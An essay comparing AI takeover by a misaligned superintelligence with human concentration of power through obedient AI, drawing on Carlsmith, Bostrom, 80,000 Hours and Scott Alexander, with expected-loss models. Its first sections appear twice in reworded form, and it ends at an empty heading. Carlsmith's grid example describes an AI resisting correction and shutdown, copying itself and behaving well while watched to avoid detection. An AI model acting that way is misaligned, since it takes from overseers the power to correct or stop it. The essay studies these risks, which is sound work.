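# Unfriendly superintelligence compared with concentrated control of AI by governments and corporations

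## The two outcomes and what a comparison of them has to include

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who expect it to arrive fear two different outcomes. In one, a system with goals of its own takes control of the future away from humanity. Earlier writers called such a system "unfriendly AI"; the usual term now is "misaligned AI". In the other, the system obeys, and a government, a company or a few people use it to rule everyone else. In both cases, almost everyone loses their say over the future, possibly for good.

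Writers on AI risk have argued for at least a decade over which of the two outcomes deserves more worry. This matters in practice because some measures against one outcome make the other more likely. For example, putting all advanced AI work into a single project would remove the race that tempts developers to skimp on safety, but it would also give enormous power to whoever ran the project.

### An AI that escapes correction

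Philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses the example of an AI system running an electrical grid to separate ordinary harm from the kind that could threaten everyone. The system's designers want it to supply two towns, but its objectives are slightly off, and during certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. The blackout in town B may be serious, but it ends. If the system breaks into outside computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid, it is gaining and keeping power that nobody meant it to have. It could then make backup copies of itself and pay people to do jobs for it, while behaving well for as long as an open move would risk detection. By the time the engineers understood what they were dealing with, they would be unable to remove it.

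No present-day grid controller would do this. Carlsmith worries about systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

Carlsmith, building on earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, argues that such a system would seek power, even if it hated no one, because power helps with almost any objective. A system will usually achieve more of its objective if it continues to exist, acquires resources, improves its own abilities and develops better technology. It will also usually achieve more if it stops people from altering that objective, so correction fails because the system has a reason to resist engineers who try to repair a faulty objective.

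Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour narrowly, as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a stock is incompetent, though it may be aligned. A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong goal. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation. An AI takeover occurs when misaligned systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Carlsmith leaves open that people might one day knowingly choose to share power with AI systems, which would not be a takeover.

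### An obedient workforce

The second outcome can happen without a malfunction. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario that begins in 2029, when a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its capabilities increase rapidly, but rivals, some of them in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by placing all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

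In this scenario, by 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, forecast collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 a few executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to because their systems draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news.

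Nobody in the story fires a shot. Unlike earlier rulers, the executives have a workforce they don't need to persuade, because it is made up of AIs that do whatever they are told. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how small groups might seize power, points out that even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project had 130,000 employees at its peak and that Amazon has 1.5 million now. Anyone directing that many people has to convince them that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

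"Human takeover" is the usual term for one person or a small group using AI to gain control over everyone else. It suggests a sudden act, such as a coup. "Concentrated control" is a wider term that also covers the Apex story, in which unchecked power builds up gradually, without a clear moment of takeover.

### Catastrophe and lock-in

People can compare the two outcomes on one scale by using the term "existential catastrophe". Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction qualifies, and a permanent regime under which everyone survives might too, so using the term does not decide in advance which outcome is worse.

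Whether a dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one measures what humanity could become. One measure is the best future still open to us. A dictator with a superintelligence could choose to build a splendid world, so on this measure his rule has destroyed nothing, even if he never makes that choice. Carlsmith notices this problem, which he says applies equally to AI systems in charge. Another measure is what is likely to happen, but then a discovery that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought would count as a catastrophe, which seems wrong. Neither Carlsmith nor Ord resolves this.

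Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can reverse. Past tyrannies ended because subjects rebelled or stopped working, the tyrant died, or a foreign power intervened. 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could prevent all of these endings. Strikes and uprisings become less effective if machines do the work and the fighting. A government run by AI systems could go on applying a dead ruler's values indefinitely. And a regime that covers the whole world has no foreign enemies. An AI takeover could become locked in in a similar way, because a capable system has reason to protect its objectives from change and to keep the power it has won.

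### The control problem and the political problem

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes two problems that come with extremely advanced AI. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. AI takeover is the worst result of failing to solve the control problem, and permanent rule by a few is the worst result of failing to solve the political problem.

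In its most serious form, the political problem of who will use AI assumes that someone can control it, at least partly. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, made this point against the founders of OpenAI, who had been discussing what would happen if a villain used superintelligent AI.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, able to solve the major problems of global coordination. A singleton could be a world democracy or a tyranny, so someone can support global coordination, perhaps to keep dangerous technologies in check, and still oppose a small group taking control of the future. Arguments over concentrated control go wrong when one side treats every call for central coordination as a call for a dictator.

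### Expected loss, and what it leaves out

The simplest way to compare two dangers is to multiply how likely each is by how bad it would be:

expected loss = probability × badness

By this measure, a milder danger can deserve more attention if it is likely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover has a badness of 100 and a human takeover a badness of 20. The expected losses are equal when the human takeover is five times as likely. In general, they are equal when the ratio of the probabilities is the inverse of the ratio of the harms. The probabilities therefore matter most to someone who thinks the outcomes are about equally bad, and hardly at all to someone who thinks one is a thousand times worse than the other.

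The comparison has to be of how bad each outcome would be if the takeover happened. A person who would actually seize the world may be much worse than the average person, and an AI that would do the same probably had something go wrong in its training.

The formula ranks outcomes, but people choose between policies, and a policy can make one outcome less likely and the other more likely. Suppose a single national AI project would cut the chance of AI takeover by two percentage points and raise the chance of concentrated control by five (invented figures again). The project would reduce the total expected loss only if an AI takeover would be more than two and a half times as bad as concentrated control. Choosing a policy therefore requires estimating how much it would change each probability, not just knowing which danger is larger overall.

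The probabilities of the two outcomes also depend on each other, and alignment is the strongest link between them. Alignment, as Carlsmith defines it, is a relation between a system and its maker, and it doesn't guarantee that the maker's goals are good. In his example, Bob is a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If Bob builds Fred, another paperclip maximiser, then Fred is fully aligned with Bob. The reliably obedient AI that safety researchers hope for is also what a would-be ruler needs.

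A small model shows how this works. Let *s* be the chance that alignment succeeds. If it fails, there is some chance *r* of an AI takeover, with badness *A*. If it succeeds, there is some chance *q* that a few people use the obedient systems to take control, with badness *H*. Then:

total expected loss = (1 − *s*) × *r* × *A* + *s* × *q* × *H*

Raising *s* shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, so better alignment lowers the total as long as *r* × *A* is greater than *q* × *H*. A person who thinks human rule would be the worse outcome (*H* > *A*) can therefore still favour alignment research, provided that misaligned systems are sufficiently more likely to take over than obedient ones are to end up serving a tyrant. Developers could also reduce *q* by building aligned systems that are less useful to a usurper. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI systems to follow the law, and testing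 the documents that set out how models should behave to make sure the models won't assist a power grab.

The model is too simple in at least one respect, because it treats ambitious people as irrelevant whenever alignment fails. 80,000 Hours expects such people to be cautious in that case, since anyone who suspects that the AI might turn on them has a reason not to attempt a coup with it. But a commenter on the LessWrong posting of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who does attempt one has to trust the AI with the means of seizing power, and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check during the coup. If the AI is misaligned, the plotter has put it in a position to take power itself. On this view, coup attempts mostly reduce the chance that nobody takes over, and some of them end in AI takeover. That seems right to me, but how much it matters depends on how many plotters would misjudge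 their own systems.

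## The two outcomes and what a comparison of them has to include

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who expect it fear two outcomes. In one, a system with its own goals takes control of the future from humanity. People used to call such a system "unfriendly AI" and now usually call it "misaligned AI". In the other, a government, a company or a few people use an obedient system to rule everyone else. In both cases, almost everyone loses their say over what happens next, possibly permanently.

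Writers on AI risk have argued for at least a decade over which of the two outcomes deserves more worry. This matters in practice because some measures against one outcome make the other more likely. For example, putting all advanced AI work into a single project would remove the race that tempts developers to skimp on safety, but it would also give enormous power to whoever ran the project.

### An AI that escapes correction

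In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) separates ordinary harm from harm that could threaten everyone, using the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. Its designers want it to supply both, but its objectives are slightly off, and during certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. A blackout in town B may be serious, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system could pose such a threat if it breaks into outside computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid, because it is then gaining and keeping power that nobody meant it to have. It could go on to make backup copies of itself and pay people to do jobs for it, while behaving well because an open move would still risk detection. The engineers might not understand what they are dealing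 with until they can no longer remove it.

Carlsmith's worry concerns AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also model the world accurately enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. The worry does not apply to a simple grid controller.

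An unfriendly superintelligence could seek power without hating anyone. Carlsmith argues, as others in the field long have, that power helps with almost any objective. A system will usually achieve more of what it is after if it continues to exist, acquires resources, improves its own abilities and develops better technology. The same is true if it stops people from changing its objective. Correction fails because the system has a reason to stop engineers from repairing a faulty objective.

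Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour narrowly, as unintended behaviour caused by a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a stock is incompetent, though it may be aligned. A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong goals; Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation. An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Carlsmith leaves open that people might one day knowingly choose to share power with AI systems, which would not count as a takeover.

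### An obedient workforce

The second outcome, concentrated control, can happen without any AI malfunctioning. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical scenario that begins in 2029, when a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The system's capabilities increase rapidly, but rivals, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by placing all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

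By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger involving Apex that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 a few executives could seize control of the council but don't need to, because their systems draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news.

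Nobody in the story uses violence. The executives have labour that doesn't need persuading, which earlier rulers lacked. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how small groups might seize power, points out that even dictators today depend on soldiers for armed force and on civil servants to govern. Those people can refuse. 80,000 Hours gives two examples of large workforces: the Manhattan Project, with 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, with 1.5 million now. Anyone directing that many people has to convince them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. An AI workforce that carries out whatever its owners order would not need convincing.

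Human takeover is the usual term for one person or a small group using AI to gain control over everyone else. It suggests a sudden act, such as a coup. Concentrated control is the broader term, which also covers the Apex story, where unchecked power builds up so gradually that nobody could say exactly when it happened.

### Catastrophe and lock-in

The term "existential catastrophe" lets people place the two outcomes on one scale. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses it to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction qualifies, and a world in which everyone survives under a regime that never ends might too, so the definition leaves open which outcome is worse.

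The definition has a problem that matters particularly for human rulers. One way to measure what humanity could become is by the best future still open to it. By that measure, the rule of a dictator with a superintelligence has destroyed nothing, because he could still choose to build a splendid world, even if he never will. Carlsmith notes this problem and says it applies equally to AI systems in charge. Another way is to measure by what is likely to happen, but then discovering that the universe is much smaller than people thought could count as a catastrophe, which seems wrong. Neither Carlsmith nor Ord resolves this.

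Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can reverse any longer. Past tyrannies have ended because subjects rebelled or stopped working, because the tyrant died, or because a foreign power intervened. 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could prevent all of these endings. If machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings become less effective. A government run by AI systems could go on applying a dead ruler's values indefinitely. And a regime that covers the whole world has no outside enemies. An AI takeover could become permanent in a similar way, because a capable system has reason to protect its objectives from change and to keep the power it has won.

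### The control problem and the political problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two problems posed by extremely advanced AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions empowered by such AI to use it for the common good. The worst failure at the control problem is AI takeover, and the corresponding failure at the political problem is permanent rule by a few.

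In its sharpest form, the political problem of who controls AI assumes that someone can control it, at least to some degree. *Should AI Be Open?*, a 2015 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, made this point against the founders of OpenAI, who had been discussing what would happen if a villain used their technology.

Bostrom also distinguished a singleton from rule by a small group. He defined a singleton as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, able to solve the major problems of global coordination. Either a world democracy or a tyranny could be a singleton. Someone can therefore support a singleton, perhaps to control dangerous technologies, and still oppose a small group taking control of the future.

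### Expected loss, and what it leaves out

The simplest way to compare two dangers is to multiply how likely each is by how bad it would be:

expected loss = probability × badness

A milder danger can deserve more attention than a worse one if it is likely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover has a badness of 100 and a human takeover a badness of 20. The expected losses are equal when the human takeover is five times as likely. For someone who thinks the two outcomes are about equally bad, the comparison depends almost entirely on their probabilities, while for someone who thinks one is a thousand times worse, the probabilities hardly matter.

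A comparison of the two outcomes has to consider how bad each would be if the takeover happened, so the relevant humans and AIs are those that would seize the world. A person who would do this may be much worse than average, and an AI that would do it suggests that its training went wrong.

People choose between policies rather than between the outcomes the formula ranks, and a policy can make one outcome less likely and the other more likely. Suppose a single national AI project would cut the chance of AI takeover by two percentage points and raise the chance of concentrated control by five (invented figures again). The project would reduce the total expected loss only if an AI takeover were more than two and a half times as bad as concentrated control. To judge a policy, one has to know how far it moves each probability, not just which danger is larger overall.

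The probabilities also depend on each other, mainly through alignment. Under Carlsmith's definition, alignment is a relation between a system and its maker, and it does not guarantee that the maker's goals are good. In his example, if Bob wants only to make paperclips and builds Fred, who wants the same, then Fred is fully aligned with Bob. The reliably obedient AI that many safety researchers hope for is also what a would-be ruler needs.

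A small model shows how this works. Let *s* be the chance that alignment succeeds. If it fails, there is some chance *r* of an AI takeover, with badness *A*. If it succeeds, there is some chance *q* that a few people use the obedient systems to take control, with badness *H*. Then:

total expected loss = (1 − *s*) × *r* × *A* + *s* × *q* × *H*

Raising *s* shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Better alignment still lowers the total as long as *r* × *A* is greater than *q* × *H*. So a person who thinks human rule would be the worse outcome, with *H* above *A*, can still favour alignment research if misaligned systems are sufficiently more likely to take over than obedient ones are to end up serving a tyrant. The value of *q* can also change. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI systems to follow the law, and testing the documents that set out how models should behave, so that the models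 won't assist a power grab and would be less useful to a usurper.

The model oversimplifies in at least one respect, because it ignores ambitious people whenever alignment fails. 80,000 Hours expects some of them to hold back, since anyone who suspects that the AI might turn on them has a reason not to attempt a coup with it. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *AI-enabled coups* was more pessimistic, arguing that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI with the means of seizing power and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check. If the AI is misaligned, the plotter has made it easier for the AI to take over. On this view, human coup attempts mostly reduce the chance that nobody takes over, and some end in AI takeover. The size of this effect depends on how many plotters would misjudge their own systems.

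The two dangers also share causes. Machines that replace human workers and AI research that speeds itself up would strengthen both a misaligned system and an ambitious human. Evidence that either trend is under way should raise the estimates for both dangers.

### Where people disagree

One view, found in Slate Star Codex, is that AI takeover would be so much worse than human control that it would be good news if anybody at all had usable control over the first superintelligence. Critics object that this neglects political risk. 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover first on its own list but also counts extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, leans towards thinking that human rule would be worse. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential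 risk*, thinks the usual framing is mistaken because he sees the danger in the power that superintelligence confers, whoever wields it.

These positions differ on how bad each outcome would be, how likely each is, and whether making one less likely makes the other more likely. Alexander expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to destroy humanity, whereas Davidson thinks that even an AI that seized power might keep broadly decent goals from its training, and that a human who seized power might be vengeful or sadistic.

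How likely each outcome is depends partly on how fast AI improves. A hard takeoff is a jump from modest to vastly superhuman AI that happens too fast for society to respond. Alexander concludes that nobody would "have" the AIs after such a jump, so who controls them matters mainly if progress is slow. 80,000 Hours reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that rapid self-improvement could give one developer a lead that no competitor or government could close.

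Measures against one danger can affect the other. 80,000 Hours says that auditing a model's objectives for tampering would hinder both human plotters and misaligned systems. It also warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make a power grab harder for executives but easier for officials. Nielsen argues that alignment work makes powerful systems easier to sell, which hastens the arrival of destructive capabilities that would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

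## The case that an unfriendly superintelligence is by far the worse outcome

OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015, and six days later Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* in reply. He thought OpenAI's founders were so worried about a few people controlling AI that they were about to make a far worse outcome, an unfriendly superintelligence, more likely.

### What OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent

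OpenAI began as a non-profit. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish and said it would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The sentence ends there on the company's website today, but in the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), it ended "as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted it the same way. Alexander's quotation also lacks the word "safely", which makes the plan look a little more reckless than the one the founders announced.

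Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the co-chairs, explained their reasons to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex. Musk thought that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, so that no single entity would be a million times more powerful than any human. He expected that OpenAI's work would eventually surpass human intelligence, but that everyone would be able to use it, not just Google.

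Levy asked whether spreading AI widely would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said that if there were only one AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it became dangerous or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. He therefore hoped that wide access to AI would protect people both from a dangerous AI and from someone using AI to do harm.

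In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection released around the time of Musk's later lawsuit.

### The home-made bomb and Dr. Amoral

Alexander opens with an alternative history inspired by H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which foresaw atomic bombs. In 1920, a group of wealthy and learned people worry that the first nation with the bomb, perhaps America, will rule the world as a tyrant. Their physicists learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is so scarce that one country could control the supply. They look for a design without uranium and find one that anybody could build from parts of a Model T engine, but a small mistake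 in building it would blow up the entire hemisphere. Pleased to have prevented a monopoly, the group sends instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

In this story, the scarcity of uranium makes a monopoly possible, but it also keeps the weapon away from careless people. Alexander thinks that publishing AI research would remove a similar protection.

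Alexander then replaces Dr. Evil, who wants to use AI for wicked ends, with Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. His rival, Dr. Good, understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral skips the tests, so he wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, making the race unfair in his favor. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral or anyone equally careless can download them, run them on a supercomputer and create a superintelligence that nobody has made safe.

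Alexander writes that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory". He thinks control is so unlikely that if anyone had it, even a villain, the most likely disaster would have been avoided. The villain's rule might still be intolerable, but extinction would be worse.

### The dangers he sets aside

Alexander isn't sure which future the founders want to prevent, so he considers several. One is a single company dominating a technology that everyone needs. He replies that Microsoft Windows was once in that position and people feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Anyone who disliked paying for Windows could also use Linux or a pirated copy. Another is AI making the rich richer and the poor poorer. Alexander finds this an odd worry about software, since copies cost almost nothing and companies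 already give away products that took millions of hours of work. He grants that the rich might get premium AIs, but he can't treat that as comparable to "human race likely destroyed".

Both answers treat AI as a product that people use. They don't address AI that replaces workers, which could ruin people who depend on wages even if they all had a free copy.

Other candidates involve political power. Alexander argues that if AI gave one company enormous political power, the government would dislike having a rival and would break the company up, as it kept threatening to do with Microsoft, or pass regulations against whatever it was doing. If someone armed with AI were on course to become stronger than the government, officials would probably act once he was a quarter as powerful as they were. He could win only if his AI became able to defeat the US military before anyone noticed or responded.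 That would take a hard takeoff, in which case Alexander thinks it would be a mistake to give everybody the research anyway.

Alexander's last case is a corporation that builds such an AI in secret. "So Google takes over the world? Fine," he writes. He asks whether Larry Page, Google's co-founder, would be a worse ruler than the alternatives, especially with a superintelligent AI to help him and an economy without scarcity. Alexander would prefer constitutional limited government, but he again says that corporate rule and an unfriendly superintelligence are not horrors on the same scale.

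So he expects competitors, cheap copies or the government to prevent the milder dangers. His only comment on the worst one is that it would be less bad than extinction.

### What the argument needs

Alexander treats publishing as a trade-off, so it has to pass the same test as the single national AI project. If it raises the chance of an AI takeover by *a* and lowers the chance of concentrated control by *h*, with badness *A* and *H* as before, publishing is a mistake when:

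*a* × *A* > *h* × *H*

If extinction were a thousand times as bad as rule by Google (an invented figure), a 0.01-percentage-point increase in extinction risk would cancel out a 10-point fall in the chance of rule by Google. No fall in that chance could offset a 0.2-point increase, because the fall would have to be 200 points, and a probability can't fall by more than 100.

With a ratio like that, Alexander's argument needs only a modest chance that takeoff will be hard and that powerful AI will also be difficult to control. In the December 2015 wording of his Slate Star Codex post, preserved in a copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, he said he thought both were true. In the version now on the blog, he only asks what would happen if they were.

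His case for a hard takeoff rests mostly on evolution. It took twenty million years to go from cows to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands to go from those hominids to humans with nuclear weapons. He suggests a scale of intelligence based on how much evolutionary work each level took, with cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. On this scale, most of the practical difference lies at the top. He also thinks that mundane limits, such as the width of the birth canal, stopped human brains from growing larger. Computers don't have those limits, so once researchers had built an AI as intelligent as a cow, they might get the rest of the way by simulating more neurons.

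The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks. Human brains changed little between the spear and the bomb, so much of that gain in power came from other things, such as accumulated knowledge and the growth of societies. The remark about adding neurons holds up better, but adding them has proved expensive. OpenAI (2024) recalled that its founders had realised by early 2017 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. A Dr. Amoral who downloaded a design wouldn't get far without that money.

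Alexander illustrates the difficulty of control with Google Maps, which still occasionally directs people to drive off a cliff despite its simple task and years of work by excellent engineers. Google can patch its maps, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being patched. A hard takeoff would make control even harder, because developers could test the AI properly only while it was about as intelligent as a cow. Good behaviour at that level would be weak evidence of how a superhuman system would behave, since it would have many more ways to cause trouble.

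The effect of openness depends on which of the two premises are true:

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow takeoff | Many roughly equal AIs exist, and it matters who controls them. Openness makes most sense here. | Developers have time to find faults, but careless people can run faulty systems. Other AIs might contain the damage. |
| Hard takeoff | Whoever gets there first has enormous power. Openness could help a Dr. Evil to be first. | The most careless developer's AI escapes and nobody can stop it. Openness does most harm here. |

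Alexander concedes the top left corner to OpenAI and bases his argument on the bottom right. He doesn't discuss the top right separately, but Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain a bad one has some chance of working there if people control enough of the others.

The bottom left corner is the biggest problem for Alexander's ranking. If AIs can become stronger than the US military very quickly and still behave well, he writes, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". Secrecy would still be sensible, but the danger in this case is a human with a decisive lead, and secrecy helps whoever is ahead stay ahead.

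OpenAI's founders discussed the essay within weeks. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that publishes court documents, includes a message of 2 January 2016 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the argument for Musk. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, openness makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware to build the unsafe kind. Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's conclusion that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that everyone should share in the benefits but OpenAI didn't have to share the science.

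Hassabis was not a neutral party. In a 2017 email listed in the newsletter's archive, Sutskever reminds Musk of his worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever also conceded a lot. Altman had told Levy that wide access would stop one party from dominating, but sharing the benefits of a secret AI doesn't do that, since whoever holds the AI decides how much to share. By late 2017 the founders were arguing over who would control OpenAI. According to OpenAI's account, written while Musk was suing the company, Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and the others refused because they felt that no individual should have absolute control.

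### The size of the lost future

Alexander takes it as obvious that the destruction of humanity would be worse than rule by Google. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gives a general argument for putting so much weight on extinction. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might have a billion years ahead of it.

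Bostrom calculates that if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, each for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Space colonies and digital minds would make the figure far larger. Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should normally maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok".

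The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they exist yet. Someone who rejects these assumptions can't rely so easily on the enormous numbers. They can still think extinction terrible, for instance because it would end projects that generations have shared.

The argument also supports Alexander's ranking only in part. Bostrom places a short-lived global tyranny below existential risks, but he counts several permanent failures short of extinction as "of comparable seriousness", including a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. The size of the lost future is therefore a reason to fear permanent losses more than temporary ones, whoever causes them. Alexander's ranking follows only if concentrated control would eventually end or would be fairly mild. Comparing permanent tyranny with extinction requires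 a separate argument.

Even for extinction, the numbers depend on what happens in later centuries. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Removing the risk for this century alone takes one factor of (1 − *r*) out of every term, so the total becomes *v*/*r*. The gain is exactly *v*, the value of one century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *High risk, low reward* draws this lesson from a similar simple model and concludes that saving the world wouldn't be our only priority. Surviving this century would be worth far more than *v* if the danger then passed, and Bostrom thinks that a technologically mature civilisation with many space colonies and superintelligent advisers might face very little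 further risk.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object to maxipok on different grounds, arguing that focusing only on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, adds that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in during the coming century. On their view, preventing a permanent but bearable oligarchy could be very valuable even if the oligarchy would not be an existential catastrophe.

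### A world that needs policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning nuclear physics fails because the secret leaks or others rediscover it. In the version he calls optimistic, people flee the cities, and governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse altogether.

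Bostrom's hypothesis is that some technology will eventually put civilisation in a comparable position unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

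He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks restricting technology and changing people's motives hold limited promise, which leaves extremely effective preventive policing and global governance. One of his hypothetical systems is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor them.

A tyrant would find such a system very useful. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused Bostrom of offering surveillance and global governance as a cure for everything. A commenter replied that Bostrom also discusses their downsides and would agree that totalitarianism presents "astronomical risks". The commenter quoted Bostrom's statement that the case for these measures is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. The commenter's reading seems fairer, since Bostrom gives one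 consideration in favor of these measures, which the risk of tyranny could outweigh.

Still, Alexander only tolerates the possibility of a monopoly, while Bostrom asks whether people should take the more drastic step of deliberately creating unprecedented powers of control. The people Bostrom fears are also rarer than people like Dr. Amoral, because they have to want destruction, or at least not mind it, whereas Dr. Amoral only has to be careless.

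Bostrom gives another example in which reducing one danger could increase the other. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it wouldn't. Suppose the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ending all life on Earth, and it would have taken ten more years to find out whether the danger was real. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't stop for a 1% risk, so they might have gone ahead to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

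If going ahead lowered the chance of that monopoly by thirty percentage points (again an invented figure), it would make sense only to someone who thought extinction less than thirty times as bad as the monopoly. Someone who thinks the two aren't on the same scale would have to refuse, though refusing is much harder when the alternative is Hitler than when it is Larry Page. Bostrom presents the case as a trap that rivalry creates, and he doesn't endorse going ahead.

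### When the government is the danger

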